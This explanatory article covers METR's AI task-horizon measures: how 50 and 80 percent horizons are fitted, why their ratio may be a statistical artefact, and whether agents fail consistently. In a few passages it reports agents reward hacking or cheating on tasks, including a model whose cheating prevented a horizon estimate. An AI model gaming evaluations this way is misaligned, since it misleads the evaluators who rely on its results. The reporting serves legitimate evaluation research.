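# High-Reliability Task Horizons and the 50 Percent Horizon as Measures of AI Alignment Progress

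## What is a task horizon, and what does the success threshold change?

A task horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and read the results until it submits an answer. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50 percent horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for its o3.

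The chart of that rise is often cited in arguments about AI policy. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that it helped spur the campaign for a slowdown in AI development. They also cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that became a reference point for climate policy.

Alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend, as distinct from whether it can, has no trend line of comparable standing. This lack matters more as capabilities improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating research at one large developer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the answer as perhaps a factor of two.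 Readers of such a figure will want to know whether alignment is keeping up, and a single measure of alignment tracked over time would let them compare the two trends.

Dependable success at long tasks is a natural candidate for a measure of alignment progress. A 50 percent horizon credits an agent with tasks it fails half the time, and a person deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised cares mostly about the failures. If an agent completes day-long tasks 99 times in 100, it has little room to ignore instructions, fake results or make honest mistakes. The horizon also has units, a method and several years of history. For these reasons, some propose tracking a high-reliability horizon, meaning one at a threshold of 80 percent success or more, and treating its growth as progress in alignment. The obvious worry is that a success rate measures outcomes, whereas alignment concerns what the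 system was trying to do. The strength of the proposal depends first on how METR calculates its horizons.

### From tasks to a curve

METR begins with a suite of tasks that vary widely in length. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. Version 1.1 of the suite, which METR used for the horizons it published up to May 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps of software work that take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes.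 The remaining five are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. A program scores every task.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and pays bonuses for success and speed. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. There are typically about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29 percent of tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are most common for the long tasks, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

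These human times are imprecise. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The standard analysis still treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty through the calculation and found that it widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any one agent's horizon.

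In METR's research, each agent typically attempts every task eight times, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine of six attempts. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where the scoring program returns a number on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For HCAST, this is the target score the human was aiming for, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes in a way the task's author did not intend, and rescore runs where necessary.

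The result is a scatter of success rates, high where tasks are short and lower where they are long. METR fits a smooth curve to it, separately for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the human time of the task, and h and β are fitted to the data. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any β, so h is the 50 percent horizon, or T50. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by 2^β. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because p is a logistic function of the logarithm of time.

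Kwa and colleagues at METR adapted the task horizon from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests. That theory defines a person's ability as the question difficulty at which they answer correctly half the time. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The 50 percent threshold is therefore the midpoint of the curve relating success to difficulty, and was not chosen as a success rate that would satisfy users.

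METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as four. It redraws families, tasks and runs at random many times, refitting the curve each time, to get the error bars.

### Reading the curve at another height

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

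T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the formula gives h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon, T80, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). T95 and T99 follow in the same way. The horizon ratio, T50 divided by T80, is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope.

In 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that year, had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. (Later runs with other versions of the tasks and software gave a T50 between 56 and 60 minutes.) Setting 4^(1/β) equal to the ratio of the two horizons, 59/15 or 3.93, gives β = ln 4 / ln 3.93 = 1.386 / 1.370 ≈ 1.01. Because β is so close to 1, doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success, which are four to one at 15 minutes and even at 59. The predicted success rate is about 33 percent for a two-hour task and about 19 percent for a four-hour task.

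A steeper slope brings the two horizons closer together. With β = 2, T80 would be half of T50. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1 and 0.77. Some later models have shown wider gaps.

Since two parameters describe the whole curve, T80 is not a separate measurement. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes the 80 percent horizon as something of an afterthought, included as a robustness check, and points out that better performance on very hard tasks can lower it. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 80 percent at a shorter task length. Results on easy tasks can also distort the fit. METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better,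 T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, while T80 almost doubled to more than two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon for any success rate q as the human time at which an agent's average success rate, over a stated population of tasks, falls to q. Under this definition, any curve that falls as human time increases can be used to estimate the horizon. When they fitted a more flexible curve, they found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80 of 15 minutes is in the middle of that range, where a small change in success rate can change a horizon substantially.

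### What a horizon is not

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, though many people misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's horizon does not give its chance of success on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent figure is therefore an average over tasks as well as attempts, and the chance of success on a particular task may be far from 50 percent. METR also does not add up the lengths of separate small tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

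A model's horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite pass mark. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the 80 percent horizons for real internal work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for matching models, which he inferred from a general index of capability. Naam found that the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

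Part of such a gap may come from context. The people METR times are closer to new hires than to experienced employees in how well they know the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

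METR's human contractors had a 50 percent horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. The contractors' failures partly reflected their incentives, and the success rate alone could not separate that effect from lack of skill. The same ambiguity matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to infer a model's alignment from its horizon.

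Recent estimates are also imprecise. Opus 4.6's T50 of about 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that long (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

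### Why METR stops at 80 percent

METR publishes T50 and T80 but not T99, although the formula would give a T99 for any agent. METR's first reason is that an accurate T99 needs many more tasks, on the order of 300 highly diverse ones in each band of length by the estimate in the note for METR. These tasks would also have to be very short, because the curve reaches 99 percent only at task lengths far below T50. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them. In the 5- to 15-minute tasks that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, people often spent a large share of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

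Errors in the tasks also make T99 hard to estimate. A broken or unfair task makes little difference to an estimate at 50 percent, but if 2 percent of the suite is broken, no agent can score above 98 percent and the estimated T99 of every model is zero. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask for near-zero error in the scoring, and for tasks that cover the whole population they are meant to represent. Choices of method, such as the shape of the curve, would also affect a T99 estimate more than an estimate at 50 percent.

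METR's last reason is that it expects to learn little from measuring horizons at higher success rates. In the 2025 paper, T50 doubled every 207 days and T80 every 204, a difference well within the margin of error, and METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, T99 would grow at the same rate as T50, but from a much lower level.

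## How has the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons moved, and is the movement real?

On METR's published figures, T50 was about 4 times T80 for the leading model of early 2025 and about 10 times T80 for the leading model of February 2026. If that widening is real, agents' ability to complete longer tasks has improved faster than their reliability on them. There are good reasons to doubt that the gap widened this much. Two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, have had ratios around 10. The ratio for Opus 4.5 fell to 6 after METR enlarged its suite and corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 falls to between 4 and 6 under several reasonable changes to the analysis.

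### The published horizons

In January 2026, METR moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, which changed the measured horizons of the same models. METR reported at the release that GPT-5's T50 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The table therefore keeps the two suites separate. Most of the old-suite figures come from METR's reports and from *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, which logs METR's announcements. The new-suite figures come from METR's data file, as Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* gave them in October 2026.

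| Model | Released | Suite | T50 | T80 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | old | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | old | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | old | 1 h 20 min | 20 min | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | old | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | old | 2 h 42 min | 30 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | old | 4 h 49 min | under 28 min | over 10 |
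| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | new | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | new | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | new | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | new | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | new | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | new | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

The old-suite T80 for Opus 4.5 is a bound. A LessWrong comment, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, put an on-trend T80 at about 28 minutes and found that the model's T80 was about a month behind trend, while its T50 was 4.5 months ahead. Other benchmarks put the model between on trend and 2.4 months ahead, so T50 was the outlier. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one. On the new suite, with METR's later correction, the model's T50 is almost the same as the first estimate,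 but its T80 is much longer.

On the new suite, every model except Opus 4.6 has a ratio of T50 to T80 between 4.3 and 6.3, with no obvious trend. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, T50 grew by a factor of 3.6 and T80 by a factor of 3.8. On the old suite, the ratio rose modestly, from about 4 to about 5.5 over nine months of 2025, even leaving out Opus 4.5.

Comparing Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were released in the same month, helps show what a ratio of 10 means in practice. Gemini has about half the T50 of Opus 4.6 but a longer T80, at 90 minutes compared with 70. On the fitted curves, Gemini succeeds on 80 percent of 90-minute tasks and Opus 4.6 on about 78 percent. Opus 4.6's curve is so shallow that this two-point difference shortens its T80 by 20 minutes. At 6.4 hours, Opus 4.6 succeeds on 59 percent of tasks and Gemini on 50 percent. Two models can therefore have very different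 ratios even when they succeed at tasks near T80 about equally often.

According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 put the public frontier at a T50 of about 12 hours and a T80 of about 1.5 hours. These figures match Opus 4.6's T50 and Gemini's T80, so the ratio of 8 between them appears to compare two different models. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models likely had a T50 of 16 hours or more and a T80 of 3 to 4 hours.

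The error bars are wide enough to cover most of these differences. Opus 4.6's T50 has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which includes the T50 of every other new-suite model except Opus 4.5. Its T80 interval of 27 to 170 minutes includes every other T80 except that of Mythos Preview. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest. METR points out in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. Sharing tasks helps less when one model is unusually good at a few of them, as Opus 4.6 was.

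### Doubling times

METR's first estimates showed no sign that the ratio of T50 to T80 was growing steadily, which would make T80 take longer to double than T50. In the original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), T50 doubled every 212 days and T80 every 213, with T80 roughly five times shorter. The later revision gives doubling times of 207 days for T50 and 204 for T80.

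For models released since 2023, METR found a T50 doubling time of 131 days on the new suite, against 165 on the old one. Some older models had lower T50s on the new suite (two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent), and some recent models had higher ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

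Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, independently refit the horizons of 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. With METR's type of curve, T50 and T80 both doubled every 121 days. When the curve could take any shape that never rises with task length, T80 doubled every 111 days and T50 every 130, so on that analysis the gap was closing.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found similar horizons with a different method. It pooled pass and fail records from METR's tasks and several other benchmarks, and used item response theory to estimate how hard each task is for AI models. It then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes. The logarithm of human time rises roughly linearly with difficulty, so each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. The best model in the data had a T50 of about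 2 hours and a T80 of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 3. The T80 varied by benchmark, from 20 minutes on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, to 66 minutes on machine-learning competitions. *BRIDGE* estimated that both horizons double about every six months, although one of its figure captions gives seven months for T80.

BRIDGE is weaker evidence for a stable gap than it looks. It gives each model a single ability score and treats the steepness of the success curve as a property of the tasks. A more able model therefore gets much the same curve, shifted toward longer tasks. The ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons can change only if longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more or less sharply than shorter tasks do, so the method comes close to assuming that the two horizons have similar doubling times. BRIDGE also relies on METR's human completion times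 to convert its estimates into minutes.

### The gap in months

A ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the horizons are growing. The calendar lag is the time T80 would take to reach the present T50:

lag = log₂(T50/T80) × doubling time of T80

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T50 is about 4 times its T80, a gap of two doublings. At seven months per doubling, T80 reaches that T50 in 14 months. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about 10, or 3.3 doublings, which take 14.3 months at 4.3 months each. The ratio grew 2.5-fold, but the lag stayed about the same. If T80 always trails T50 by a fixed number of months, faster progress alone widens the ratio.

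However, this coincidence depends on Opus 4.6. For the other models measured on the new suite, ratios of 4.3 to 6.3 imply lags of about 9 to 11 months at the current doubling time. If those models are the better guide, the wait for 80 percent success has shortened since early 2025.

The formula assumes that T80 will keep doubling at its present rate throughout the lag. That rate has changed before. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. METR also found a speed-up of perhaps a factor of two in Anthropic's research, and if horizons sped up by the same factor, the lag would halve. The calculation uses T50's doubling time for T80, because METR's figure of 129 days is for T50. It also treats one model's T80 as a point on the trend, so a model with an unusually low T80 will appear to have a long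 lag that could disappear with its successor.

The horizons of earlier models give a rough check on the formula. Mythos Preview's T80 of 3.1 hours lies between the new-suite T50 of o3, about 2 hours in April 2025, and that of GPT-5, about 3.6 hours in August 2025. So the early version of Mythos Preview could do 80 percent of the time what the best models of 8 to 12 months earlier could do half the time. The same comparison for Opus 4.6 gives a lag of 10 to 12 months. This is shorter than the 14 months from the formula because T50 grew faster than one doubling every 129 days over that year.

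### How much of Opus 4.6's ratio survives a different analysis?

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how METR's horizons change under other modelling choices. Barry focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest T50 at the time. The suite has few tasks near that length, so assumptions about the curve matter more for this model than for others. The table gives the model's horizons under some of these choices. Entries marked "about" are calculated from Barry's percentage changes or rounded figures.

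| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | T50 | T80 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As METR first published it | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Regularisation error corrected (METR's current fit) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Weibull curve instead of log-logistic | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 8 min | about 10 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min | about 8 |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
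| Adjusted for noise, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5.2 |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min | about 5 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4 |

METR intends to choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely, but until 3 March 2026 its software mistakenly also subtracted a regularisation penalty proportional to β², of the kind statisticians use to prevent extreme estimates. The penalty made every curve shallower than the data warranted. On a log-odds scale the fitted curve is a straight line whose position depends mainly on where most of the tasks lie. Flattening the line generally moves T80 towards shorter tasks, and for a strong model, whose T50 lies beyond most of the tasks, it moves T50 towards longer ones. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's ratio of T50 to T80 by a quarter.

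Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect, and no software fix removes it. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Suppose it predicts 99.9 percent and the model fails one run in ten. Each failure then lowers the log-likelihood by ln(1000), or 6.9, whereas a curve predicting 90 percent would lose only 2.3. The fitting procedure can most easily reduce that loss by flattening the whole curve. Opus 4.6 passed 98 percent of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the suite. Its few failures on short tasks are enough to flatten the curve. In the altered record described earlier, with no failures under 15 minutes, the ratio falls to about 4, in line with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

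Those failures are real and matter to anyone who needs dependable behaviour, but they provide little information about tasks of an hour or half a day, even though the curve uses them to estimate success at those lengths. Opus 4.6 may not be the only case. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* observed that xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest ratio before Opus 4.5, had also failed oddly on tasks of two seconds and two minutes. Barry multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional lapses. This brings Opus 4.6's ratio only to about 9, so a ceiling of that size removes just a small part of the distortion.

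Failures on long tasks can lower the ratio between the two horizons by steepening the fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all the tasks between two and four hours long, but there were only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. *How to game the METR plot* argues that these failures pulled the curve below the success rates METR observed on tasks of half an hour to two hours. They also steepened it, so the early ratio of 3.9, from which any widening is measured, is partly a result of those six tasks.

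Cheating inflates recent models' measured success rates on long tasks. Metavert notes that reviewers in METR's May 2026 risk report judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Any illegitimate successes that reviewers miss will raise T50 and flatten the curve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that counting reward hacks as successes would have raised T50 from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

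#### Noise in the human times

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Some tasks that METR lists at one hour take a skilled person 20 minutes, and some take three hours. Mixing them makes the fall in success appear to start earlier and end later than it does. The longest listed times are probably exaggerated as well, because the highest values in a noisy set tend to have the largest upward errors. Barry expects the noise to push T80 down for all models, and to push T50 up for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

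Barry estimated the size of the effect with SIMEX, a technique that deliberately adds more noise. Barry created 200 altered versions of the human times at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each version, and measured how the horizons moved as the noise increased. Extending that trend back to zero noise gives an estimate for perfectly measured times. For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered T50 by 36 percent and raised T80 by 9 percent. With METR's own curve and the full suite, the corrected ratio of T50 to T80 is 6.0. Barry repeated the analysis with three other curves, with and without the public tasks, and the resulting ratios all lie between about 4.4 and 6.

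This is the strongest reason to think the jump to 10 was an artefact, but it is an extrapolation. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's T50 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, so the true correction could be small. As a simpler check, Barry also capped all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent T50s by only 10 to 15 percent.

The correction applies to the older models too. Barry roughly estimates that T80 should rise by about 20 percent, and that noise made little difference to T50 before Opus 4.5. On those figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio would drop from 3.9 to about 3.3. The ratio would still have grown modestly across models, from a little over 3 to perhaps 5 or 6.

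#### Public and private tasks

About 15 percent of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes T50 by 5 to 10 percent for most models, but lowers it by 40 percent for Opus 4.6. This is because Opus 4.6 did much better on RE-Bench than Opus 4.5. Its success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on one problem, and from 25–50 percent to 86–100 percent on three others.

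Barry thinks that the successes are genuine but that a few tasks have too much influence, and this seems right. Training on the public tasks could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The problems require steady optimisation of a measurable score, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. However, a model that excels at a handful of eight-hour problems gets a long T50 and a shallow curve, regardless of how its reliability on one-hour tasks has changed.

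### One slope for every model

Barry also compared curves by how well they predict results left out of the fit. For every model and task family, Barry removed that family from the model's record, refit the curve, and predicted how the model would do on the missing tasks. The comparison included curves with thicker tails, a Weibull survival curve, and methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed T50 by a factor of about 1.5 and T80 by a factor of about 2.

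The best predictor, which was also among the simplest, keeps METR's log-logistic curve but gives all models the same slope, so that only h varies. Barry had first moved each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and found that predictions kept improving as the slopes moved closer together, until all models shared a single slope. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests. The shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

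If a fit uses the same slope β for every model, the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons cannot change. That ratio is 4^(1/β), or about 5 in Barry's fit. T80 is T50 divided by this constant, so the T80 trend from this fit has exactly the same doubling time as the T50 trend.

The evidence that the gap is constant comes from predictions on tasks left out of the fit, because citing that constant ratio itself would be circular. If Opus 4.6 really had a much shallower curve than GPT-5.2, using its own slope should improve predictions of its results on those tasks. Across the models as a group, individual slopes made predictions worse. So most of the variation in METR's published ratios, including the jump to 10, is probably noise from estimating slopes with about 230 tasks.

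That noise could still mask a slow drift. Fitting a separate slope for every model is an inefficient way to look for one, since each slope has its own error. Letting the slope change gradually with release date would add only one parameter and would be a fairer test of whether the gap has widened over time. Until such a test finds a drift, the shared slope is the better default. The published ratios are consistent with a change from about 4 to about 5 or 6, but the evidence for a larger change is weak.

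### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The shared-slope fit still assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption. In their first model, the log-odds of success are

α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the particular AI, and f is a flexible curve, called a spline, that converts human time into difficulty. All AIs share β and f. Their second model adds random variation in difficulty between tasks and between families, and allows for the tendency of repeated runs on the same task to agree. Both models predicted held-out results better than the plain shared slope on all 12 measures. The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

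This changes what a ratio means. In the first model, T50 and T80 are always the same distance apart in difficulty:

f(log₂ T50) − f(log₂ T80) = ln 4 / β

The distance in minutes between the two horizons depends on how steep f is between them. If a model's success rate drops from 80 to 50 percent across the flat stretch, the ratio between its horizons will be very large, because tasks there must get much longer to become that much harder. Once both horizons are past 30 minutes, the ratio shrinks again, even if the model has not become more consistent at a given level of difficulty.

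Gulyas's free-form curves have this pattern. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a ratio of about 4. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had a T80 of 2.4 minutes and a T50 of 45 minutes, on opposite sides of the flat stretch, for a ratio of 19. Six months later, o3's T80 had crossed the whole stretch to 51 minutes, and its ratio was below 2. METR's straight line smooths over this episode, so its published ratios don't show it.

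Individual free-form fits are unstable, and Gulyas's T50 trend is noisier than the one from METR's curve, so the ratio of 19 is imprecise. Gulyas found that the free-form curve predicts held-out results better than METR's, but such curves were not among the best performers in Barry's stricter test, which withholds whole families. Still, the two analyses agree on where the ratio should grow.

The flat stretch does not explain the gap for Opus 4.6, whose 50 and 80 percent horizons are both well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that their statistical models nearly match the shared-slope fit for the strongest AIs. They warn that there could be other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than a day. If so, the ratio between the horizons will change again as AIs reach them.

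The 80 percent horizon (T80) also depends on how 80 percent success is defined. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that it can mean success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a random task of that length. In a simple symmetrical model, both definitions give the same 50 percent horizon, but T80 is shorter for random tasks because some are unusually hard and lower the average success rate. This difference in T80 grows as tasks of equal length vary more in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons use the random-task definition, as does any estimate meant to describe a whole population of tasks.

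### Where measurement stands now

The new suite has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models well. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR therefore published Mythos Preview's T50 as "at least 16 hours", although its data file gives an estimate of 17.4 hours. METR tested an early version, which Barry describes as notably less capable than the April release, so both horizons probably understate the released model's abilities.

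METR had anticipated the problem. In November 2025, when testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. On the old suite this composite had a T50 of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the tasks METR suspected of being faulty. That was a generous estimate of the longest horizon the old suite could measure, and Opus 4.6 came close to it or passed it within months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work on longer tasks for this reason.

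The shortage of long tasks adds more uncertainty to T50 than to T80. Mythos Preview's T80 of 3.1 hours is in a range where the suite has plenty of tasks. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, a factor of about 4, while the T50 interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than 6. For Opus 4.6, the factors are about 6 for T80 and 11 for T50. For the models with shorter horizons, the two factors are about equal, or T80's is slightly larger. At the frontier, T80 is now measured more precisely than T50, though METR still reads it off a curve that depends partly on the long tasks.

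As of October 2026, Metavert had found no published T80 for any frontier model newer than Mythos Preview. METR's horizon page, last updated on 8 May, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without horizons. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a T50 because the model cheated so often. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with cheating runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust and gave no T80. Longer tasks would help estimate T50 more precisely but would not resolve how to score runs in which the agent cheats.

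## Do agents fail at random, or do certain tasks always defeat them?

An 80 percent success rate at one task length can describe two different agents. Agent A always solves the same 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has an 80 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. METR's curve depends only on the average success rate at each length, so the two agents would have the same T80. Running each task several times would distinguish them.

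| On a randomly chosen task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Four runs all succeed | 80% | 41% |
| At least one of four runs succeeds | 80% | 99.8% |
| The next run succeeds, after one success | 100% | 80% |
| The next run succeeds, after one failure | 0% | 80% |

Someone delegating a one-time task takes the same risk with either agent. The difference matters when a task recurs or when someone can check the result. A company that needs the same report every week could try agent A once, then keep using it if the first report is right and give the job to a person if it is wrong. With agent B, a good first report doesn't make the next one more likely to be right, and about ten of the year's reports will be faulty. But agent B is the better choice where checking is easy, as with software that has thorough tests. Its user can rerun it until the tests pass,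 while rerunning agent A on a task it has failed doesn't help. Agent B's errors are also easier to notice because its runs will often disagree, whereas agent A may return the same wrong answer every time.

Agent A's consistency is much less useful for new work. Given ten different tasks, each agent has an 11 percent chance of completing them all. To do better with agent A, its user has to know in advance which tasks it can't do. METR found that agents tend to do worse on messier tasks, but that isn't enough to predict whether agent A can do a particular task.

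### Repeated runs in METR's data

Real agents fall between A and B, and on METR's tasks they are closer to A. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its T50, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore got the same result in all six attempts on about two thirds of these tasks, whereas an agent with an even chance on every task would do so on only 3 percent.

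If GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, it would succeed half the time overall, as its T50 implies. But a second run on the same task would succeed 83 percent of the time after a success and only 17 percent of the time after a failure. GPT-5 would succeed in all four of four runs on 35 percent of tasks, compared with 6 percent for an agent with an even chance on every task. One trial run would therefore be quite informative about whether GPT-5 can do a task, even at a length where it succeeds only half the time on average.

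"Always" here means in every one of a handful of runs. An agent that solves a task 90 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of passing six runs in a row, so the third of tasks that GPT-5 always solved probably includes some it would occasionally fail. Six or eight runs are enough to distinguish tasks an agent can usually do from tasks it usually can't, but too few to distinguish 90 percent reliability from 99 percent.

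Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AIs and all 228 tasks. An AI's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected from the shared-slope curve if runs were independent. The expected figure is already high because many tasks are so easy or so hard for a particular AI that its runs would agree anyway.

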